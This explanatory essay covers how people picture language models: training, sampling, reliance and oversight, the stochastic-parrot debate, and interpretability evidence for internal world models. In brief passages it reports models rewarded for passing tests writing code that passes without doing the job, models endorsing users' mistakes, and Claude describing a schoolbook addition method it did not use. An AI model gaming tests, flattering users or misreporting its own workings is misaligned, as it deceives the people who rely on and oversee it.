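# What people think language models are, and how it affects checking, reporting and policy

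## What is a mental model, and what must one know about chatbots to judge it?

A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers train on text until it gives good probabilities for what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Most people who use a chatbot, report on one or draft rules for one have never studied how it works, so they rely on some picture of how it produces its answers. They may think it looks them up, strings likely words together or reasons them out. Psychologists call such a picture a mental model. Mental models could plausibly affect whether a user checks a citation, or what a legislator thinks there is to regulate.

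### Mental models of calculators and cars

The idea goes back to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to predict events and decide what to do. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts and a crank that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Researchers in human-computer interaction later borrowed the term. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, describes a user's mental model as an understanding of what a system contains and how and why it works, detailed enough for the user to try out an action mentally before taking it.

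Real mental models are usually messier than that. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) describes experienced users of pocket calculators who pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit took an extra keystroke or two, but it worked on every calculator, so they did not have to remember which machines needed it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run", and that they need not be technically accurate as long as they get people to a workable result. Judging someone's picture of a chatbot therefore means asking both whether it is true and whether it leads the person to do sensible things, since the answers can differ.

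Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, separate functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which also cover how and why it works. Someone with only a functional model of a computer can use it for years and not know what to do when it fails to power on. Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely, though. The National Academies report reserves it for knowledge of how a system works, while Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use it interchangeably with "folk theory", an informal explanation that laypeople build for a system they cannot inspect. They add that interviews, drawings and prediction tests rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

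Adaptive cruise control illustrates the difference between functional and structural models. It holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. A driver with a functional model knows which lever sets the speed and which button changes the gap. A driver with a structural model also knows that the radar detects what is directly in front, and so may miss a motorcycle or a car drifting towards the shoulder. The two models usually serve drivers about equally well. But if the car ahead changes lane and the radar misses a slow motorcycle in front of it, the cruise control speeds up, and only the driver with the structural model has reason to expect this.

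Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, tested that situation in a driving simulator with 78 drivers. One group saw slides on how to operate the system; the other also learned its functions and limits. On a test afterwards, the second group answered 92% of the questions about limits correctly, against 47% for the first. In the three events where the cruise control failed to respond, the better-informed drivers kept a greater distance from the obstacle (p = .04). Those who switched the system off also did so sooner, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .07). There were eight collisions, five of them in the less-informed group, but that is too few to support a conclusion. A bigger problem is that the researchers sorted people into groups by a screening quiz rather than at random, and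 18 of the 39 drivers in the informed group had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of 39 in the other. The study is decent evidence that understanding and safer driving go together, but weaker evidence that the slides caused the safer driving.

People do not seem to learn the technology's limits by owning it either. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, cite a survey in which 72% of owners were unaware of some critical limitations. In their own survey, only 27 of 287 users of driver assistance in China understood cruise control and lane centring relatively well.

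The lesson might not carry straight over to chatbots. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Use to Oversight* that the failures of AI writing assistants can be subtle and that the harm often does not follow at once. An invented date in a fluent paragraph is much easier to overlook than a motorcycle in the windscreen, even for a reader who knows that such errors happen.

### From training text to a chatbot's answer

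A structural model of a chatbot needs four parts, and the first is pre-training. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's connection strengths, its weights, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text x of T tokens:

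p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | all earlier tokens), or for short, p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose each word in the text "the cat sleeps" is one token, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sleeps" 0.02 after "the cat" (invented figures). The whole text then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The same calculation gives the probability of any other three-word text.

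The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for anything that assigns probabilities to texts, from a phone keyboard that only counts which word tends to follow which to a hypothetical system that understood every sentence in a library. It specifies what the network must output but not how the network computes it, and much of the argument about language models is about how they do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that the network forms internal representations of patterns in its data that no programmer wrote in. The result is a "base model", which continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

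Sampling is how a trained model produces text. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 60% to "Canberra", 30% to "Sydney" and 10% to "Melbourne" (these numbers are also invented, and a current model would do far better). A program draws one token according to those odds, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Developers can sharpen the odds with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%. Many users are surprised that the same question can get different answers on different days, even when nothing is broken. Many are also surprised that the same process produces both true and false answers, which is why a hallucination, a false or invented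 statement that the model presents as fact, reads just like the text around it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by changing its probabilities, while the loop stays the same. The safety report describes several methods, including supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward outputs that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or code that works. A program that does this checking is one kind of verifier. The choice of reward matters because people can prefer a wrong answer, whereas a correct proof passes its check regardless of people's preferences.

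Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that did not write out steps answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and favoured the coffee beans. According to the same report, earlier capability gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training, but gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Someone who knows only about pre-training therefore misses a growing share of what makes a chatbot work.

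The last part is everything around the model. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, which combines models with a chat interface, web access, links to other applications and processing of the content that goes in and out. Some systems include a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. When a chatbot searches the web, software sends a query and places text from the pages it finds into the model's input. This is called retrieval, and the system does look something up, but the model still writes the reply token by token and can misreport a page it has just received. Other tools work in much the same way. The model writes a request, a calculator or a code interpreter carries it out, and software adds the result to the model's input. With more software of this kind, a model can work through a long task on a computer, and developers then call the system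 an agent.

### Reliance and oversight

This knowledge matters in practice only if it changes which outputs people accept and which they reject. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

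Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two readers decide which ones to use.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer (appropriate) | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects a correct answer (underreliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (overreliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects a wrong answer (appropriate) | 16 | 4 |
| Answers accepted in all | 80 | 80 |

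Both readers accept 80 answers, and if a survey asked how far they trust the chatbot, both might well say four out of five. Yet the first reader catches 16 of the 20 errors and the second catches four. The second reader rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, one in five, and would have done as well by rejecting a fifth of them at random. A single trust score cannot separate these two people, because each of them has two error rates. The score also measures trust rather than reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust is a state of mind while reliance is an action, and that people short of time may rely on a system for reasons other than trust.

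Counting mistakes can also mislead as systems improve. If the chatbot were right 98 times in 100, a reader who accepted every answer would make only two mistakes, fewer than either reader in the table. But she would catch neither of the chatbot's errors, which matters if one of them concerns a drug dose.

Experimenters often use a finer pair of measures, which appear in both *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, counting only those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first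 kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 0.75 and 0.40. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1, so the two scores together distinguish both habits from good judgement.

Laboratory measures of reliance simplify how people actually rely on chatbots. The method requires a first answer from the person, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't have one. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's output may be partly correct, or may concern a matter with no agreed right answer.

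Oversight is broader than reliance. Rismani and colleagues, drawing on the EU's AI Act, describe it as a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's outputs may be inappropriate or harmful. When the output is an answer, the user can check it before using it. The lawyer can look up the case, and the programmer can test the code. There is less opportunity to intervene when the system takes actions, because an agent that edits files or sends messages may have completed a mistaken action before anyone reads about it. The user therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may access or change, and needs some way to watch it, stop it and undo what it did.

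A wrong mental model can do damage even when the chatbot's answers are all correct. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that the version-control program Git leaves out of a project's shared history. Programmers often put password files on that list. If the belief is mistaken, the passwords may go to an outside company, even if the agent writes good code.

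### Four accounts of a chatbot

Informed people argue over three accounts of what a language model does. In the autocomplete account, it only continues text with likely words. In the world-model account, it has learned internal representations of what text describes, and computes with them. In the filtered-sampling account, it draws from patterns in human writing, while later training, checks and filters select what the user sees. Surveys show that the public most often holds a fourth view, the lookup account, in which a chatbot retrieves a stored answer from a database.

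"Filtered sampling" is a nonstandard label for descriptions that involve a broad source and a later selection. People who use such descriptions may disagree about how much the selection adds.

Research on how software should explain itself offers a test for all four. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, "it predicts the next word" is a true description of the pre-training task, but people dispute the claim that a model "only" predicts the next word, which treats that description as complete.

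## Is a language model just autocomplete?

The autocomplete account starts from two facts that nobody in the field disputes. Developers first train the network to predict the next token, and the finished system writes its answers one token at a time. A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" does something similar on a small scale. Many people conclude that such a system cannot reason or find anything new. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper quotes Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in 2025 that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses" about the next word and not by thinking. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that choosing one word at a time works against "new ideas and insights".

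The autocomplete account describes some systems well. Piper installed GPT-2, an old and weak base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued her sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history in the tone of a textbook. A question in the middle of a document is often followed by something other than its answer, which is why GPT-2 didn't answer hers. Someone who thought of the model as autocomplete would have expected roughly this output.

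### The stochastic parrots paper

The best-known statement of the autocomplete account is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about other topics, including the energy and money that large models require, the biases in their training text, and the research effort spent on beating language tests. The parrot comparison appears in a short passage on why people mistake machine text for communication. Bender and her colleagues call a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

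They argue that a language pairs forms (sounds or spellings) with meanings, and that the model has no access to the meanings because its training data contains only the forms. Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, had illustrated this in 2020 in what Elizabeth Weil, in a New York magazine profile of Bender, calls the octopus paper. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes one islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

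The 2021 paper also points out that a text's coherence comes partly from the reader, because people automatically interpret language by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, even when there is no speaker. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so readers had no hint that anything was wrong. More fundamentally, the paper warns that text like this enters conversations without any person or organisation being accountable for whether it is true.

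That worry doesn't depend on how capable the models are. The claim about meaning does depend on it, at least as most people use the claim, and the evidence for it in 2021 came from older models such as BERT and GPT-3. Researchers had found that some of these did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". According to the essay, progress has refuted some of them, but the one about accountability still holds. The essay is less fair when it treats the original definition as a description of simple word-frequency models, because the 2021 paper itself contrasts those models, which look back only a few words, with the newer networks that stay on topic for paragraphs.

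Bender and Mitchell both returned to the subject in 2026. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell's post, "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", separates language models from the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and she says the phrase does not apply to the systems. She also defends it as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people hear fluent language and infer a humanlike mind behind it. In another passage, which a commenter quotes under the essay, one of the paper's authors denies that parroting means replaying stored text and says that the model recombines small spans according to what is probable.

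In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated products, from protein-structure programs to face matching, and so creates the illusion of one technology that learns flexibly. She describes a language model as a machine for generating synthetic text. She is right that a protein program and a chatbot are different things, but her argument is weaker for chatbots themselves, since a single model now translates, writes software and does mathematics.

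Even sympathetic readers have trouble with parts of the original passage. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who went through it sentence by sentence, understands "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He has the most trouble with the passage's claim that generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human ratings to tune their models towards an imagined reader.

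### Why prediction does not rule out reasoning

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the inference that a system trained to predict cannot reason. He thinks it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does afterwards. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction.

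Alexander finds a closer parallel in a theory of the brain called predictive coding. On this theory, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when a prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The child can then add, even though she learned by predicting.

The same could happen in a network, because predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it did. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. A doctor who writes up a case only has to record what happened, but a network that fills in the blank in "bat farmer presents with a cough and then ___" has to predict what is likely to happen. It can improve at first by learning that "fever" often appears near "cough", but to keep improving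 it eventually has to capture something about the disease.

Alexander also describes work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. The researchers found that the network represents its position in the line as a point on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. This method can't be inferred from the training objective.

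All this shows that the inference is invalid, but not that any particular model reasons. A phone keyboard is also a predictor, and it has learned little beyond which words go together. The neuroscience matters less than the space Alexander gives it might suggest. He concedes that the match between brains and networks is inexact, and his point about evolution would hold even if predictive coding were wrong.

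Writing one token at a time does not rule out reasoning either. A mathematician also writes her proofs one symbol after another, and the chain rule from the previous section would apply to her as well, because each possible next word has some probability given what she has written so far. The order in which words come out does not limit how much computation goes into choosing each one. It does mean that a model cannot change a token it has already written, which is a handicap. Writing out intermediate steps reduces this handicap, since the model can correct a mistake in its working before giving the answer.

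### From "what came next?" to "what earns reward?"

Developers also no longer train models only to predict text. In pre-training, the target is whatever token came next in a document, whether or not it was correct. If a forum post claims that 17 × 24 is 398, training on that post makes the model more likely to continue "17 × 24 is" with 398. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model instead writes many attempts at the problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408. Training then makes the attempts that passed more likely, including their intermediate steps.

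In symbols, pre-training maximises log p(x), the log-probability of texts x from the training data. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

J = Σ_y p(y | q) × r(y)

where q is the question, y is a possible attempt with all its working, and r(y) is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails. If a model puts a total probability of 0.2 on attempts that end in 408, then J is 0.2, and training pushes it towards 1. No human-written solution appears in the formula. The model can earn its reward with working that nobody has ever written down.

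*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses chess as an analogy, treating each move as a token and a whole game as a sentence. A model that learns to predict the moves in amateur games will tend to reproduce amateur blunders, because they are part of what it has to predict. If developers instead reward the model for winning, training favours good moves that amateurs miss.

One of Piper's readers objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right that the output is still a probability for each possible next token. But after training on rewards, the probability of 408 no longer estimates how often a human writer would put 408 there. It is part of a procedure for getting the answer right, so "prediction" is an odd word for it.

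The same reader made a better point, that nearly all of a model's information comes from pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, because if the model never produces a passing attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. Piper makes nearly the opposite claim, that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from later training. Neither offers a measurement, and since each stage depends on the other, it isn't clear how to divide the credit fairly.

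### A test from mathematics

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Mathematicians had not yet solved the problem, so a system that could not find anything new could not have solved it.

The training data cannot have contained the solution, because nobody had one. Text that merely sounded like mathematics, which is what one would expect from autocomplete, would not have been enough either, because a mathematical argument fails if a single step does not follow.

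A defender of the autocomplete account could reply that a network trained only on prediction still couldn't do this. That may be true, but hardly anyone uses such a network, so the reply doesn't apply to chatbots. A defender could also say that solving such a problem is not real reasoning. The Quanta essay rightly treats the science of AI reasoning as unsettled, and a correct solution doesn't establish what happened inside the network. But if no output could count as evidence of reasoning, denying that a model reasons cannot help anyone decide which answers to check.

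### Embers of autoregression

The autocomplete account is more useful as a theory of errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what weaknesses to expect in a system that grew out of next-word prediction, or autoregression. They too compare training with evolution, but they use the comparison to argue that a system's origins can cause weaknesses without dictating everything it does. Some biologists, for example, blame human back pain on our descent from animals that walked on four legs.

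"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding rule works equally well for a sensible sentence and a string of unrelated words. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable word sequence and only 13% when it was improbable. When reversing lists of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

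GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on similar but rarer ones. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common online than one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With the shift of 12, it turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

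Bayes' rule shows how such errors can arise. In an invented example, a model has partly decoded a message and is left with two candidate sentences. The letters favour the correct sentence by three to one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in ordinary text. Combining these odds makes the wrong sentence more likely, by ten to three. If the model had decoded the letters with near certainty, how common each sentence is would hardly matter, so the effect should shrink as models get better at decoding.

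In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. The gap came back when they made some of the tasks harder. When every word began with the same letter, o1 was noticeably worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than at ordinary sorting. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

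These percentages are out of date, because GPT-4 and o1 are far behind current models. They also never described everyday use, because McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models would fail often enough to study. Later evidence is mixed. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested popular models on newly invented language puzzles and found that the models did worse than simple statistical baselines.

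Letter counting, by contrast, was once a famous weakness and is now close to solved. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models answered correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of it, over 3,000 trials per setting. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting, while the other four went from 70.5% to 99%. The experiment did not vary how probable the right answer was, so it cannot show whether the old bias persists. It does show that a weakness can depend heavily on a setting that many users never look at.

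### Errors the account predicts and errors it hides

Someone who thinks of a language model as autocomplete has good reason to expect errors that look ordinary, such as an invented court case with a plausible name or a wrong but likely date. They also have reason to check for errors wherever the truth is less common than something close to it. The model may give the answer to the familiar version of a riddle when one detail has been changed, or replace an unusual spelling of a name with the usual one. Piper advises readers to predict that Claude will do what a very smart, very motivated person would do. That works for many tasks, but readers following this advice would not have predicted GPT-4's trouble with the cipher, since a person who can shift letters by 13 places can shift them by 12.

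The autocomplete account is a poor guide to what a chatbot can get right. Piper was modifying a video game with Claude Code, a programming agent, when the game crashed. She told the agent that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the image, read the message and changed the code to fix the crash. A user convinced that the system only strings likely words together might have underrelied on it, either by never asking for help or by rejecting a correct fix.

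Comparing a language model to autocomplete also hides errors that come from later training. A model rewarded for pleasing people may endorse a user's mistake, and one rewarded for passing tests may write code that passes them without doing the job. Neither failure has much to do with which words are common on the internet. The comparison is least helpful for agents, because their actions take effect at once, while a keyboard's suggestion does nothing until somebody accepts it.

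## Does a language model contain a model of the world?

People who reject the autocomplete account often think a language model predicts text well because it has learned how the things described in the text behave. Researchers can test parts of this claim by examining the numbers inside a network while it runs. Their findings support the world-model account in one sense of "world model" and much less in another.

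### A weak sense and a strong sense

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if some of its internal numbers correspond to facts about its subject and it uses them to produce its output. A network that predicts chess moves would qualify if it predicted them from an internal record of where the pieces are. In the strong sense, a world model is a single coherent picture of how things are and what causes what, which the network uses wherever it applies. Someone who understands gravity can use the same understanding to explain a falling cup, a tide and a satellite.

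Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the weak sense precise. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room, w, into an image, α(w), and the early layers of the robot's network turn the image into internal numbers called activations, f₁(α(w)). The network contains a world model if a simple function g can read a simplified description of the room, φ(w), from those activations:

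g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The description might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g has to be simple, usually a weighted sum, because a complicated g could compute the position itself. For the world model to count as learned, an equally simple function must also be unable to compute the description from the raw image. Correct output is not enough to show that a program has a world model, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of all possible move sequences, and few people would call the table a model of the game.

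In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss two further requirements that lead towards the strong sense. The internal picture should be coherent across the whole subject, and the system should be able to use it to simulate what would happen if something changed.

### How Othello-GPT keeps track of a board it never sees

The best-known evidence for the weak sense comes from Othello, a two-player board game played on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

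In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated Othello games. A list such as "E3, D3, C5" names squares but doesn't describe the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because the Othello-GPT result held when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and trained the network again. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

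The next step was to look for the board inside the network. After each move, every layer of the network holds a list of 512 activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a fact from this list, such as whether square E6 is empty. Researchers know the true board, so they can train the probe on some games and test it on others. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

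score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is now a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose a network has only two activations, x = (2, −1), and b is 0. If the weights are (1, 0) for "mine", (0, 1) for "yours" and (−1, −1) for "empty", the scores are 2, −1 and −1. The probe classifies the square as "mine" because that score is the highest.

Linear probes did badly at first, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to use a slightly more complex one. At its best it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. When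 the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75% for black and white.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In the invented example, adding 4 × (0, 1) turns x into (2, 3). The scores become 2, 3 and −5, and the probe now reads "yours". If the network uses this information, it should start to predict moves that would be legal if the disc belonged to the other player.

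Othello-GPT's predictions largely matched the altered board when Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited its activations to change one square. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions after the edit had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and that the network therefore cannot have seen in training, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results just by adding a direction to the activations, as in the example above.

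So Othello-GPT has a world model in the weak sense, but it does not seem to have one in the strong sense. Nanda and colleagues noticed that in the second half of a game the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, perhaps because shortcuts are enough when few squares are empty. Later work, summarised by Millière and Buckner, found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. For example, a rule might apply only when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular arrangement. There is also no evidence that the network plays out future moves, although its training did little to encourage this, since it only had to predict legal moves and never had to win.

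### Inside larger language models

Researchers have found similar internal variables in language models, even though a chatbot's subject matter lacks a board game's exact rules and small number of squares. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and Tegmark could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, an older model from Meta. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg advise caution about results like this. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so the network may have had to infer little.

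Anthropic's 2024 research on Claude 3 Sonnet went further by intervening in the model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers found a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they strengthened the feature and asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, the model named the bridge.

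Researchers use probing to test for a variable they have thought of in advance. In circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, they instead start from a single prompt and follow how the features it activates influence one another on the way to the answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for which Claude 3.5 used at least two routes at once. One started from "plays" and "sport" and made every sport more likely, including basketball and football. The other started from the name and favoured basketball while suppressing the alternatives.

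The model did arithmetic in a similar way. To add 36 and 59, it estimated that the sum was about 92 and separately worked out that the last digit had to be 5, which together gave 95. Nobody taught the model this method. When Anthropic's researchers asked it how it had got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

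The model was trained to get sums right, but it probably learned to explain them from people's written explanations. Nothing in that training forces its explanation to match its method, which makes the mismatch less surprising. A chatbot's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what the network did.

### Street maps and planetary orbits

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program can easily make good predictions without containing a model of the world. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until it is full. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move without keeping any record of the board.

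They then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. Of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. To test whether it had a coherent map, the researchers took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The streets ahead are the same either way, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this network scored 0.10. A second network, trained on random routes, scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

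The problem appeared when the researchers forced the shortest-route network to make detours. With a random legal turn 1% of the time, the share of its journeys that stayed on real streets fell from 99% to 69%, and with random turns 10% of the time it fell to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings did far better, with 74% of its journeys still valid when 75% of turns were random.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-wandering network and found a proper map, although the earlier results had looked like strong evidence that the networks had none. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the taxi's recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network made the correct final turn in more than half of the trials for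 94% of the intersections they could test.

The network's errors came from misidentifying its position on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. This happened mostly on long journeys that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A person with an accurate map who loses track of where they are would make similar mistakes.

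The reanalysis corrects the earlier conclusion for one network but not for the others. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections passed the same decoding test. Both studies suggest that training data matters a great deal and that a network can do its usual task almost perfectly with a poor map.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a comparable test in physics. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explained why and applied to much else. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems until its predictions were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

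F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that had found the law should have learned this task easily. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions across many other systems, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five samples. One formula did not involve distance at all. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a comparison model recovered Newton's law every time.

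The test is harsh in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which a network given only positions can hardly infer. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. This is less of a problem for our own solar system, where the planets' masses never change and the sample forces supplied in training could have made up for the missing information. The result is good evidence that predicting orbits did not give this network a reusable law. It doesn't rule out internal variables for position or speed, which would be a world model in the weak sense.

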